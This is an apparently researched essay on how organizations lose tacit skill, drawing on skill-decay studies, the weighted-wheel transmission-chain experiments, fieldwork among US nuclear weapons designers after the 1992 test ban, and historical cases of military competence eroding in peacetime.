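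Arthur and colleagues also found a smaller loss for physical tasks (0.75), which need strength or coordination, than for cognitive tasks (1.15), such as problem solving and decision making. This is weak evidence that planners lose their skill faster than welders do, because a cognitive task such as memorizing nonsense syllables has little in common with planning. They also left out studies in which people rehearsed the task in their heads during the gap. Earlier research had found that such rehearsal helps more with cognitive tasks, so a planner who keeps thinking about old problems might well lose less skill than a welder who has stopped welding.

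They also found that people lost 0.94 standard deviations of skill when tested under the conditions in which they had learned, and 2.07 when the conditions had changed. Only four results involved changed conditions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a restarted production line often has a new building and new equipment, so even returning veterans may find that their old habits no longer fit.

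Most people in these studies had only recently learned the task, and 88 percent of the results that Arthur and colleagues used came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of research closer to the workplace, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations. Earlier reviews had also concluded that overlearning, or practicing well beyond the first success, is the best protection against forgetting. A mechanic who has fitted the same part for twenty years has overlearned it far more than any experiment would allow, so the monthly rates probably overstate how much veterans lose.

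These rates of skill decay are more relevant to people who train once and rarely practice. Tatel cites a study in which only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after earning their certificates. An organization that trains a reserve crew for a closed production line but gives it no further practice should probably expect a similar loss of skill.

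### The weighted wheel

Even a worker who forgets nothing will eventually retire, leaving the organization with only what the successor learned. Researchers simulate this turnover with a transmission chain, in which each participant starts from the previous one's results. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published such an experiment in 2019, using university students in Lille, France.

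Derex and colleagues ran 14 chains of five students. Each student tried to make a wheel roll down a one-meter track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 wheels (12⁴). Students had five tries and saw the wheel's speed after each one. The next student in the chain received the settings and speeds of the previous student's last two wheels. Part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did, which gave students a reason to pass on good wheels.

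The wheel's speed depends on how easily it spins and how well it starts. Weights close to the axle make it easier to spin, but weights farther out at the top and on the downhill side help it start moving, so the fastest wheel is a compromise. According to Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Rachel Kendal of Durham University warned that even physics and engineering students did not find the task intuitive.

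The wheels became faster down the chain. On their last try, the first students averaged 123.6 meters per hour and the fifth averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so the chains closed roughly 70 percent of the gap between the first students' average and that maximum.

The students' understanding did not improve along the chain. After the five tries, Derex and colleagues showed each student ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether there was no difference. The first students got 4.60 right on average and the fifth got 4.47. Guessing would have given about 3.3, so the students knew something about the wheels.

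In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory of the wheel for their successor. The wheels improved about as fast as in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both the axle effect and the starting effect, and 18 received an irrelevant one. Those who inherited a theory about the axle mostly built balanced wheels. They did better than other students on questions about the axle and worse on questions about the start, probably because they had built few wheels that could have shown them the starting effect. A written explanation can thus make successors less likely to notice what it leaves out.

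### How a refined process hides its conditions

The chains improved because students kept the fast wheels, whether or not they knew why those wheels were fast. A production crew can improve a process in the same way, by keeping changes that are followed by a better product. Often the supplier, the season or the machine operator has changed too, and the crew doesn't need to find out which change mattered. After years of this, the product may well depend on features that the crew chose for another reason or never chose at all. The students had only four settings to consider, but ten settings with 12 positions each would give about 62 billion combinations, and nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

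An unrecognized condition of this kind does no harm as long as each crew copies the whole process, but it becomes dangerous when someone changes the process based on an incomplete theory. A student who believed that only the axle effect mattered might tidy up an inherited wheel by moving its top weight inward, which would make it slower. The Fogbank engineers made the same kind of mistake when they removed an impurity without knowing that the material needed it.

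The wheel experiment also shows that a lack of understanding is harmless when the record is complete. Each student received every setting of the last two wheels and could have rebuilt either exactly. Factory records can't be this complete, because the people who write them must decide what counts as a setting. A crew that doesn't understand its process can keep it running by copying, but after a production break its successors have only the written records to copy, and they need to understand the process well enough to work out what is missing.

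### Whether understanding matters after all

Osiurak and Reynaud, psychologists in Lyon, argue that research on how technology improves has concentrated on social learning and neglected people's ability to reason about physical objects. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their team objected to the Lille experiment's test of understanding because "no difference" was one of the three possible answers but never the right one. Students who expected each answer to be right equally often might have chosen it a third of the time, which could have hidden what they knew.

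The objection is reasonable but probably can't explain the whole result. If students gave a third of their answers to the wrong option however much they knew, every generation's score would be about a third too low, and a real gain in understanding would look smaller but still be visible. However, the Lille estimate could have missed a small gain, because its margin of error included a rise of up to 0.25 points per generation, or one point out of ten over four handovers.

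The Lyon team built its own wheel, wrote a longer test of understanding without the "no difference" option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reports that this time understanding rose along with speed, and concludes that technical reasoning is important for acquiring and improving a technique. But the rise doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster, because students later in the chain inherited better wheels and may have learned more from looking at them.

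To settle this, an experiment has to vary how much there is to understand. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex did so in two experiments with 900 participants, reported in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*. Some participants adjusted the weights on a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders that followed the same rules, without knowing that a wheel was involved. For a third group, the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so each slider setting had a fixed score but the scores followed no pattern.

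All three groups improved down the chain, even the one with no pattern to find. This shows that technique can improve without understanding, as Derex had argued. But people did better when there was a pattern. In the first experiment this was partly luck, because people like to set sliders evenly and balanced wheels always roll. Saral and colleagues removed this head start in the second experiment by using unequal weights and rewarding slow wheels. People with a pattern to find still earned about 4 pence more per try, mostly because they did better in the first three generations. Seeing the wheel gave no further benefit.

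Understanding therefore seems to help people find a good method sooner but not to be essential for keeping or refining it. The early advantage may have faded partly because the best settings in the second experiment were close to settings at which the wheel would not roll. Still, a production restart resembles the early part of the chain more than the later part, since the new crew has few working examples and many possible settings, so the Lyon team's view may be more relevant to restarts than to production lines that are already running.

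How much of this carries over to real work is uncertain. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg. Its participants mostly chose sensible positions for the weights, which suggests that they understood something about the wheel before they began. The article concludes that the task is less about improving a device than ruling out poor arrangements until a good one is left.

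The Lille students also worked alone for about 20 minutes, for less than €30, with no colleagues and no records beyond the last two wheels. Their most unrealistic advantage was probably seeing the wheel's speed on a screen after every try. Keeping what works is a good method only if people find out quickly what worked. A plant whose products sit in storage for decades may wait years for a clear result, and so may a general staff in peacetime. Neither can rely on trial and error as the students did, so understanding probably matters more to them than the wheel experiments suggest.

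### When only a few people are left to learn

In a chain, each generation is a single person, but real crews have several members who can learn from one another. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, groups are more likely to build up improvements over generations when they are larger, or when their members are only partly in contact. They also do better with teaching or language than with less accurate ways of passing on techniques. Partial contact probably helps because separate subgroups try different methods and can later combine the best ones.

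A calculation with invented numbers shows why group size could matter so much for a difficult technique. Suppose each trainee has a 20 percent chance of mastering it, and one master is enough to teach the next generation. The chance that at least one trainee succeeds is about 99 percent with 20 trainees (1 − 0.8²⁰) and 49 percent with three. Over three generations, the technique has a 97 percent chance of surviving in the large group and a 12 percent chance in the small one. Cutting a workforce from 20 to three can therefore endanger a technique even if each trainee is as able as before and has an equally good teacher.

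An organization with a small workforce can compensate by teaching each person better. If more time with the expert raises each trainee's chance of learning the technique to 60 percent, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of three trainees will succeed. In the sapphire case, one well-taught member of the Glasgow team was enough to carry the skill to Stanford. But the calculation assumes that trainees succeed or fail independently. Three trainees with the same teacher are likely to misunderstand the same things, and there may be nobody left who learned the technique differently and could correct them.

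## Fieldwork among weapons designers who can no longer test

Like the students with their wheels, American nuclear weapons designers could once check their work directly, by setting off explosions under the Nevada desert. The last test, Divider, took place on September 23, 1992, after Congress had voted that summer to end the testing program.

The country kept its warheads, and every year the weapons laboratories must certify that each type would still work. As warheads age, their materials decay, corrode and slowly lose their shape. Replacement parts also differ a little from the originals, since suppliers close and safety rules change. Someone has to decide whether each difference matters without a nuclear test, the most direct way to check.

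These decisions depend on judgment rather than manufacturing skill, so they are more like strategy than making Fogbank is. Several social scientists have interviewed the designers or worked among them to learn how they acquire this judgment and whether they can pass it on.

### The argument for uninvention

In a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi challenged the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. One group of American scholars had compared the discovery of these weapons to the discovery of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi agreed that explicit knowledge of nuclear weapons is here to stay, because so much of it is already public. But they suggested that after a gap of about two generations in design and production, the tacit knowledge might be gone and a country would have to reinvent the weapons.

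The argument depends on whether designers need tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked first at the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By early 1943 physicists understood the basic idea of an atomic bomb well enough to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner reportedly told a friend that assembling a bomb would be easy once they had the nuclear material. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 people, including assistants and secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

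The project needed most of the extra people to turn the idea into an object. They had to shape unfamiliar metals and invent instruments to record very fast events. They hired an entomologist to handle tiny samples. In 1944 they had to abandon one planned weapon when they found that plutonium from reactors differed from the small amounts they had studied.

The wartime history shows that the physics was only a small part of what the laboratory needed to know. It is weaker evidence that the rest was tacit, because much of what the staff learned was measurements and engineering results they could write down. A later team with those records would need less time than the first.

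### What designers said about judgment

For their second kind of evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so the two researchers asked how designers work rather than what they design.

By then designers relied heavily on computer programs called codes. A modern code had between 100,000 and a million lines, and the laboratories ran it on some of the fastest computers in the world. The designers still regarded every code as an approximation. They adjusted each one to match the results of past tests and would not use a new one until it could reproduce them. They considered a prediction pretty good if the energy released in the test came within 25 percent of it.

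Even a successful prediction could mislead the designers, because a test mostly showed the combined result of everything that had happened inside the weapon, and several models might explain the same result. One designer said that a model could look right in some circumstances and be completely wrong in others, and nobody would know which those were. Designers also said that a code sometimes gave the right answer without their knowing why, much as the students had built fast wheels without understanding them.

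Designers said they used judgment to cover these gaps. An experienced designer has a sense of which parts of a code to trust, and of how age or a quirk of production will affect a weapon. One of them tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and gave up because it was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned it by working beside senior designers and having their proposals criticized. One designer at the Livermore laboratory in California, the rival of Los Alamos, told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that he had seen men in tears over how their ideas were received.

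Part of this judgment concerned small defects. Production plants sent the laboratories reports on parts with nicks and scratches, because throwing away or fully testing every such part would have cost too much. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled about 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. Designers still have to make such decisions about aging warheads, and a new designer can't learn from a nuclear test which of the old decisions were right.

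MacKenzie and Spinardi worried that later designers would trust the codes too much, which makes sense because knowing when to doubt a code is part of the judgment that might disappear. A designer who has seen a test miss its prediction badly has a reason for caution that a colleague who has only run simulations lacks. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality* describes a related problem, that people who know only the top layer of the programs can do impressive things with them but depend on others who understand the layers underneath.

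MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge an obvious weakness in their interviews. Some of the testimony came from a long campaign against a test ban, and the designers were also defending their jobs. If judgment fades without tests, the country has a reason to keep testing and to keep employing the people who do it. Supporters of a ban hoped that weapons expertise would fade, so they also had a motive to call it fragile, and had done so since the 1950s.

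The designers had also spent their careers on refined weapons, in which a small change could spoil the result. Simpler and larger weapons tolerate more error, and it is less clear how much judgment they require. The interviews are therefore better evidence about maintaining the existing American warheads than about whether another country could build a crude weapon.

### How the knowledge spread to other laboratories and countries

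Livermore's early experience suggests that having the documents and the nuclear material is not enough to build a weapon easily. The laboratory had access to the diagrams and data from Los Alamos when it opened in 1952, but few of its staff had designed a weapon before, and bad relations between the two laboratories made it hard to work together. Its first test, in 1953, was so weak that the tower holding the device was still standing afterward. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955.

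As with the TEA laser, a laboratory seems to have failed because it had the details but not the experience. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different from what Los Alamos had done. It might have succeeded sooner by copying, so its failures were partly due to its ambition.

The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy an American design. The Soviets worked only from documents, including a description and diagram that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to a courier in 1945. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that both programs still looked more like reinvention than copying.

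The historical record also contains the best evidence against their argument. By the time they wrote, five countries had followed the United States in testing nuclear weapons, mostly without much personal contact with an earlier program. As far as is publicly known, all five succeeded on their first test. If the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon were as hard to transfer as the skill of building a TEA laser, at least one of them would probably have failed.

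MacKenzie and Spinardi respond by limiting what they mean by uninvention. A country that starts again knows from earlier programs roughly how hard the job is. It can borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons work, and it may find a simpler way to make a crude weapon. Even after a long gap, rebuilding would therefore be difficult but not impossible, which makes "uninvention" a misleadingly strong word.

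### The Nth Country Experiment

The Nth Country Experiment tested the case for tacit knowledge more directly. Between 1964 and 1967, three newcomers to weapons work designed a nuclear weapon on paper, and reviewers judged the design credible. MacKenzie and Spinardi also mention reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified sources.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that designing a weapon requires a long apprenticeship. The newcomers had no senior designer to learn from and needed only a few years, less than the five years that one of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees thought a new designer needs to become useful.

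But nobody built the weapon the newcomers designed, so they never had to do the work that comes after a paper design. That work is why wartime Los Alamos grew from a planned 43 people to thousands. The newcomers also had reviewers to tell them that their design was credible. A country restarting after two generations might have nobody who could say so with authority.

The experiment is even less informative about the American designers' present job. The newcomers could choose any design they felt able to defend, whereas someone responsible for an old warhead has to accept another person's design and decide whether it will still work with a slightly different part. Someone who can design a simple weapon may not be able to judge a change to a refined one, just as someone who can write a short program may not be able to tell whether it is safe to alter a line in a large one.

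### Three generations of designers

Gusterson began his fieldwork at Livermore in 1987, while the laboratories were still testing regularly. Gusterson (2005) later divided the history of weapons science into charismatic, routine and virtual periods. He took the first two names from the sociologist Max Weber, who described how the authority of inspiring founders gives way to ordinary procedure. In the virtual period, scientists can no longer test weapons, so they rewrite old codes for new computers, run laser experiments, and reinterpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been sitting in filing cabinets.

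Gusterson calls this pattern involution, meaning that work becomes more elaborate while producing less that is new. His periods, which he admits are schematic, suggest that inventive work began to decline before the test ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi had also heard that weapons design was becoming routine by the 1980s, and that some designers found it dull. If so, the designers working in 1992 may already have had less practice at inventing weapons than their teachers, though they had plenty of practice at refining and testing them. Resuming tests would not by itself bring back the kind of experience the founders had.

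In 1996 Gusterson told MIT News that the debate over the test ban treaty had split Livermore by age. Older scientists thought they still had to explode weapons to test them, while younger ones believed they could simulate some aspects of a test.

This split has at least two possible explanations. The older scientists may have known about errors that simulations miss, or they may have overvalued the experience that gave them their standing. The younger scientists also had a reason to be optimistic about simulation, since their careers depended on it being good enough. Collecting more opinions would not settle which group was right.

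### A community without its main event

McNamara based *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006) on six years at Los Alamos, where she arrived in 1997 as a doctoral student in anthropology. Weapons scientists joked to her that they were relics and dinosaurs. One senior engineer, whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests, asked her how to save a dying culture.

They had reason to worry about staff numbers. Los Alamos shrank from about 15,600 employees to fewer than 12,500 between 1993 and 1995. From 1993 through 1996, it hired about 115 scientists and engineers while more than 400 left.

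McNamara thought that concentrating on what each expert knew missed a large part of the problem. A nuclear test could take several years to prepare and involve hundreds of people, including physicists, machinists, drillers, crane operators and electricians. She was confident that no single person had ever understood all of it. Newcomers started on a small part of the work and took on more responsibility with each test. They learned their own jobs and whom to ask about everything else.

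An organization could therefore lose knowledge of this kind without losing any people. In 1993 Los Alamos still employed many of those who had carried out the last test, but it no longer ran tests that brought them together. Something similar happens on the production lines in earlier sections, where two workers who each remember their own tasks may have forgotten how to coordinate them. Interviewing each worker separately might not reveal the problem.

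McNamara was nevertheless more optimistic than MacKenzie and Spinardi. By 2006 she found the weapons programs "remarkably healthy", considering the retirements and the long moratorium. She attributed this to a shared identity. New employees went through security checks, learned to keep secrets, and heard old stories of failure and success. They came to see themselves as part of a group responsible for the nation's security. One young designer, who had joined after a doctorate in high-energy physics, told her he was "learning the lore" from two of the laboratory's most respected designers.

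McNamara's explanation of why people stay and want to learn is convincing. People who think their field is finished have little reason to spend ten years learning it. But a committed community may still make poor judgments, and commitment might even make its members slower to admit a mistake. McNamara says a sense of mission is necessary but not sufficient. She was also close to the people she studied, and she published her paper through Sandia, the laboratory that engineers many of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads.

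### Relearning how to compromise

In 2007, Sims offered a different answer to the uninvention argument. Designing a weapon takes knowledge from several specialties, and Sims found that this knowledge changes rather than simply vanishing. An important part is what Sims called transactional knowledge, which people use when dealing with other specialties. A designer needs some idea of what an engineer can give up, how hard to press for a change, and when a compromise would do too much damage.

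For example, a physicist may want a heavier part because it leaves more room for error, while an engineer needs to save weight so that the warhead fits its missile. Even if both know their own subjects perfectly, they will produce a poor design if neither can explain what problems the other's request would cause.

Refurbishing an old warhead gives designers and engineers less practice at compromising with one another, because the original designers already settled most of the trade-offs. The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a new design, so it reopened them. According to Sims, designers and engineers had to relearn how to compromise while they worked on it.

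This is good evidence that a gap had weakened the skill and that a real project could revive it. It also suggests that keeping individual experts may not be enough to preserve expertise, since a laboratory could keep an excellent physicist and an excellent engineer for fifteen years and still find them out of practice at working together.

However, the teams still included people who had made such compromises before testing stopped, so the project does not show whether a team without veterans could have done the same. Nobody built the warhead, so the teams' compromises were never tested in production or in an explosion.

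### How the laboratories try to pass judgment on

The laboratories began organized efforts to preserve knowledge soon after testing stopped. Los Alamos started an archiving program in the early 1990s, and Livermore began a similar project in 1993. Sandia filmed groups of experts discussing past projects and made the recordings searchable.

Archives and interviews are most useful to people who know what to look for. McNamara spent an afternoon with a retiree who was adding notes to data from a test in the 1980s. Someone without test experience might not know to allow for the many things that could have affected the quality of the data. "This is all in my head," he told her. His notes could help a future reader avoid only the mistakes he thought to mention.

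The MIT Press Reader describes a similar worry about an expert in the programming behind current work. His memory was so good that he had never written down much of what he knew. When he was about to retire, his colleagues started an effort to record him and other departing scientists on video. His competence may have caused the problem, since he had little reason to write things down while he could remember them and people could ask him.

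McNamara criticized these projects for treating knowledge as something a laboratory can capture and store. A drawing or memo made sense to the people preparing a particular test, but it lost much of its context once the test was over. Later readers have to use it in their own work before it means much again.

Los Alamos National Laboratory has since made its archive much easier to search. In its spring 2026 magazine, the laboratory describes Terrier, a chatbot on its classified network that covers more than two million documents, including records from Rocky Flats. Staff first interviewed weapons experts to map important ideas and how they connect. They estimated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue everything by hand, so they now use language models to summarize documents and pick out keywords, which experts can review. When a researcher asks a question, Terrier finds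 documents that address it instead of writing a general answer.

Terrier should reduce one common kind of loss, in which a laboratory has the answer on file but no one can find it. The division leader in charge of the archive says the Rocky Flats records, for example, already help with decisions about making pits. But a search tool can't supply what the retiree knew unless he wrote it down, and a young researcher who doesn't know that an instrument was unreliable may never ask about it.

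Training is closer to the older way of learning. In the late 1990s, senior designers at Los Alamos created TITANS, a two-year classified program in which new designers wrote a thesis and defended it before experienced ones. Sandia gave about a dozen junior engineers a year of full-time training in its weapons work. These courses let veterans correct a newcomer's reasoning, which a video can't do. But the veterans could judge that reasoning only against their own experience of tests, and after they retire, their replacements as examiners will have learned in the same courses.

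New employees still need this training because they can't get it anywhere else. Gibson, a communications specialist at Los Alamos, writes that no university can teach the details of nuclear weapons outside a secure setting. She describes Dominic Simone, an engineer who had joined about two years earlier. He had worked with nuclear technology in the Navy but never on the design of a nuclear weapon.

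Building something may be the most useful training, but it can cause political trouble. The more closely practice resembles real design work, the harder it is to persuade outsiders that it is only practice. In 1998 Sandia engineers were planning a flight test of a bomb guidance system, which managers called an exercise to keep the designers' skills sharp. Critics accused the laboratory of evading congressional limits on weapons design, and Sandia cancelled the test.

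### Stewardship as a substitute for testing

Stockpile stewardship, the government's program for maintaining warheads without explosive tests, also gives designers something to practice on. They examine aging weapons for changes and decide what to repair. A former director of Los Alamos described this as a cycle of surveillance, evaluation and response, which replaced the old cycle of design, test and production.

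Surveillance gives designers real decisions to make, and some of those decisions have visible results. If engineers predict that a part will corrode and find it corroded a few years later, they learn that their prediction was right. But designers get no such feedback on most of their judgments about whether a nuclear explosion would still go as planned, so a designer may approve fifty small changes over a career and never learn that one of them was a mistake.

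Experiments without a nuclear explosion fill part of this gap. At one Los Alamos facility, scientists detonate mock weapon parts, with another metal in place of plutonium, inside a steel vessel and take x-ray images. Designers can then compare their predictions with what happened. In September 2025, staff at another facility used a proton beam to film a plutonium sample's response, the facility's first such experiment since 2007. One of the lead scientists had worked on that series since 2016.

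A designer may see few such experiments through. One x-ray experiment at Los Alamos took eight years, though it was unusually troubled and the facility has carried out more than eighty others. Each experiment also covers only part of what happens in a weapon. A designer still has to use a code to combine the parts, and the interviewees said they most needed judgment for this step.

Since about 2000, the laboratories have tried to make this judgment more explicit by calculating margins and uncertainties. In an invented example, a quantity must reach 100 for a weapon to work, and the designers predict 130, which leaves a margin of 30. If they think their prediction could be off by 10, the margin is three times the uncertainty, and they can be fairly confident. If it could be off by 40, the true value could be as low as 90, and the weapon might not work.

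Designers using this method have to state how unsure they are, and their colleagues can dispute the number. Livermore has even called the method a better way to certify weapons than testing. But somebody still has to decide that 10 is the right figure for the uncertainty, and the estimate may leave out an error nobody has thought of. Before 2007, the Fogbank team would have had no reason to include the missing impurity in such a calculation.

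It is unclear how much judgment the laboratories have lost. The fieldwork records what designers believe about their own ability and what they fear about their successors' ability, but it does not measure either group's competence. The absence of a known failure is also weak evidence of competence, because a designer's mistake about a nuclear explosion could go unnoticed as long as nobody sets one off. Mistakes by the strategists outside the laboratories who plan how to deter an attack could go unnoticed too.

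A senior designer at Los Alamos told McNamara that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had never needed an exam because nuclear tests showed who was good. He wondered who would certify the next experts. Someone who was 30 at the last test turned 64 in 2026, so new designers have few years left to ask colleagues who worked when weapons were still tested.

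Simone and his colleagues are developing the W93, which Gibson describes as the country's first new nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. Unlike most designers since 1992, they can practice designing a warhead, negotiating with other specialties and preparing for production while a few veterans are still available to criticize their work. Unless the United States resumes explosive testing, they will have to certify the W93 without detonating one.

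## Historical evidence on whether strategic competence erodes without practice

Strategists in a long peace are in much the same position as weapons designers who cannot test. Nobody carries out most of their plans, so they seldom learn which ones would have failed. The argument that their competence fades, as production knowledge does after a line closes, has four steps:

1. Strategic judgment is partly tacit. An experienced commander may sense that a plan is failing without being able to explain how.
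2. People learn this judgment by executing operations, or by working beside someone who has.
3. If a generation passes without execution, because of a long peace or because machines have taken over the work, nobody hands the judgment on.
4. The organization does not notice the loss until it needs the judgment.

The argument fails if any step is wrong. For example, if strategists can learn enough from books and games, they would lose little competence in a generation without war.

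### The Royal Navy between Trafalgar and Jutland

In 1805 Nelson's captains won at Trafalgar largely by acting on a shared plan instead of waiting for orders. On May 31, 1916, the Royal Navy outnumbered the German fleet at Jutland, but the Germans escaped. In *The Rules of the Game*, the historian Andrew Gordon tries to explain the difference. Rielage's *Book Review* sets out Gordon's argument from the viewpoint of a serving US Navy captain.

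Gordon puts much of the blame on signaling. After the Napoleonic Wars, new flag systems let an admiral direct the movements of every ship, and they worked well in peacetime drills. In a real battle, smoke would hide the flags, and gunfire would bring down the masts and kill the signalmen. But the navy went decades without a major fleet battle, so its officers got used to waiting for signals.

Admiral George Tryon tried to bring back a looser style of signaling, in which captains followed the flagship's movements and what they knew of the admiral's intentions. In 1893 he ordered two columns of ships to turn toward each other when they were too close together. The admiral leading the other column doubted the order and hesitated, but then obeyed. Tryon's flagship sank in the resulting collision, and he drowned. According to Rielage, people unfairly blamed this style of signaling for the accident,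 and Tryon's death held up reform for decades.

Gordon thinks that officers absorb doctrine from the atmosphere of their service as much as from teaching, which supports the claim that military judgment is partly tacit. During the long peace, the Royal Navy's officers not only lost some of that judgment but also absorbed peacetime habits that they mistook for knowledge of war. Managers who restart a production line with new workers know that the workers are new to the job, whereas these officers had long experience, but much of it was poor preparation for war.

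Peace can also make it harder to choose good commanders. Gordon observes that every military officer who proved incompetent had earlier shown qualities his superiors rewarded. If admirals promote officers for neat drill, a navy can end up with worse commanders even if nobody has forgotten anything.

At Jutland, several British ships saw the Germans slipping past during the night and failed to tell the commander, John Jellicoe, which is the kind of passivity Gordon describes. But initiative alone was not enough. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review* (2008), Gordon classes David Beatty, who led the battlecruisers, as one of the navy's rebels. Beatty was bold but careless about detail, and his poor coordination with a squadron of powerful battleships may have saved some German ships.

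Other historians dispute how much culture had to do with the result. Steven Wills, a retired US Navy officer who was studying for a doctorate in military history, replied to Rielage in a comment below the review. He blamed faulty shells and crews who had bypassed safety measures in the gun turrets to fire faster. He also pointed out that Jellicoe twice brought the guns of nearly 40 battleships to bear in poor visibility. John Kuehn, who teaches at the US Army's staff college, agreed in the comments that Jutland was not a defeat, but thought the navy had serious cultural problems.

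Jutland is better evidence about tactics than about strategy. When German destroyers attacked with torpedoes, Jellicoe turned his fleet away and lost contact with the enemy. Lawyers, Guns & Money doubts that Nelson would have turned away, but thinks that destroying the German fleet would probably not have shortened the war by a day. Britain was already blockading Germany and mainly needed to avoid losing its own fleet. In 1914 Jellicoe had told the Admiralty that he would turn away if he suspected a torpedo or mine trap, and the Admiralty had approved.

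Many of Jellicoe's captains at Jutland had probably lost the habit of initiative. Jellicoe himself had a sound grasp of what the battle was for, although he had never commanded a fleet in a major battle. Jutland therefore counts slightly against the claim that strategic judgment depends on experience of execution.

### The US Army after Vietnam

American troops left Vietnam in 1973 and invaded Iraq in 2003, a gap of about one military career. *Learning to Forget* (Fitzgerald, 2013) follows the Army's thinking on counterinsurgency (fighting rebels who live among the population) across those years. Interest declined in the 1970s and revived in the 1980s, when the Army called such wars low-intensity conflict. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan then made the subject urgent.

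Fitzgerald argues that armies construct the lessons of past wars to suit their present needs. After Vietnam, the US Army wanted to prepare for a large war against the Soviet Union in Europe, and it had little use for lessons about guarding villages. This differs from a skill fading because the people who have it retire. Many Vietnam veterans served for another 20 years, but the Army did not ask them to teach what they knew about insurgents.

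The clearest sign of a loss is how the Army fought in Iraq. Krepinevich and Watts (2009), in *Regaining Strategic Competence*, point out that until early 2007 most American commanders there concentrated on capturing and killing insurgents, an approach that closely resembled the "search and destroy" approach that had failed in Vietnam. The United States took nearly four years to settle on a strategy that prioritized protecting Iraqi civilians.

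But the Army may not have had much competence of this kind to lose. Krepinevich had argued in an earlier book that during the Vietnam War the Army concentrated on North Vietnam and neglected the insurgency in the South. If so, it was repeating an old mistake in Iraq. Some programs in Vietnam did try to protect villages, so some soldiers had relevant experience, but protecting villages was never the Army's main way of fighting.

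Sapolsky objects in *Anatomy of a Bad Idea* that the Army had remembered Vietnam well. It knew that counterinsurgency is a nightmare when the enemy has a safe refuge, the local allies are corrupt and incompetent, and soldiers must avoid killing civilians. On this view, the Army avoided such wars because it had good strategic judgment.

Even if Sapolsky is right about the judgment, the Army had reason to keep some counterinsurgency skill, because presidents decide which wars it fights and can send it into one it advised against. His objection suggests that the Army dropped counterinsurgency deliberately, much as the weapons complex stopped making Fogbank when it expected no more orders.

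The recovery drew on both written knowledge and experience. David Petraeus, who took command in Iraq in 2007, was too young to have fought in Vietnam, but he had written a doctoral thesis on its lessons and had commanded a division in Iraq in 2003. Jack Keane, a retired general who helped design the new strategy, had fought in Vietnam. It is hard to tell whether the two men would have managed as well with reading or experience alone.

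### Nuclear deterrence after the Cold War

The Defense Science Board (2008), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the skills behind American nuclear deterrence, from building weapons to planning their use. Its task force thought this expertise was partly implicit and nobody could acquire it overnight. It warned that the country faced about $100 billion of decisions on nuclear forces with "an eroded capability to think about these issues".

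There was good evidence that practice had declined. Bomber crews had last practiced nuclear alert, keeping loaded aircraft ready to take off, in September 1992. Later exercises ended soon after the aircraft were ready, so they did not show whether crews could keep them ready for long. Senior leaders did not routinely take part in war games involving nuclear forces.

The armed services also usually left enemy nuclear attacks out of their exercises. In the few exercises the task force heard about that included one, organizers tended to reset the exercise because the decision-makers did not know what to do. This is close to a direct test of strategic competence, but the evidence is anecdotal, and the task force did not compare these leaders with those of the 1980s.

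The nuclear mission had also lost status. In 1990 a two-star general or admiral had main responsibility for it on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer. By 2007 a colonel or Navy captain had the job. An ambitious officer could reasonably conclude that nuclear work would hurt their career, and the services would then have fewer experienced people to teach the next generation.

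The Air Force's problems became widely known only after it mistakenly sent missile parts to Taiwan in 2006 and airmen moved nuclear weapons between bases without authorization in 2007. Investigators then found that expertise and discipline in the Air Force's nuclear work had seriously eroded, according to the Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management, a separate panel that the defense secretary appointed in 2008.

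This supports the claim that organizations notice such losses late, although some people had noticed this one earlier. In 1998, a Defense Science Board study recommended that the Pentagon reverse the decline in the value it placed on nuclear experience. Ten years later, the board reported that the Pentagon had not done so. The study's warning had less effect than an embarrassing accident.

Both incidents were failures of handling rather than strategy. If planners in 2008 were less competent than planners in 1985, the reason cannot be that they had never carried out their plans, because neither group had fought a nuclear war. Cold War planners kept up their skills with exercises and constant alerts.

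Schlesinger, a former defense secretary who led the panel on nuclear weapons management, also found widespread inattention to deterrence among senior officials. But Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reports that the Navy had kept up credible stewardship of its weapons. The Navy had gone just as long as the Air Force without using a nuclear weapon, but its missile submarines kept patrolling after the bombers stopped standing alert, which may have preserved its habits better. Regular practice and management attention therefore seem to matter more here than experience of war.

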